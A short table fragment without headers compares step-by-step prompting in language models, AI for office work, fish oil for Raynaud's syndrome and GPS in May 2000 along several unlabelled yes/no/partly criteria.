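| Step-by-step prompting | Yes, in large enough models | Yes, a missing idea | Only once somebody had thought of it | Partly: scores rose at once |
| AI for office work | Partly: some of it is still unreliable | No | Partly | Not so far |
| Fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome | Yes, in 59 articles | Partly: the idea also needed a trial | Partly | No |
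| GPS in May 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the president | Only for makers of new products |
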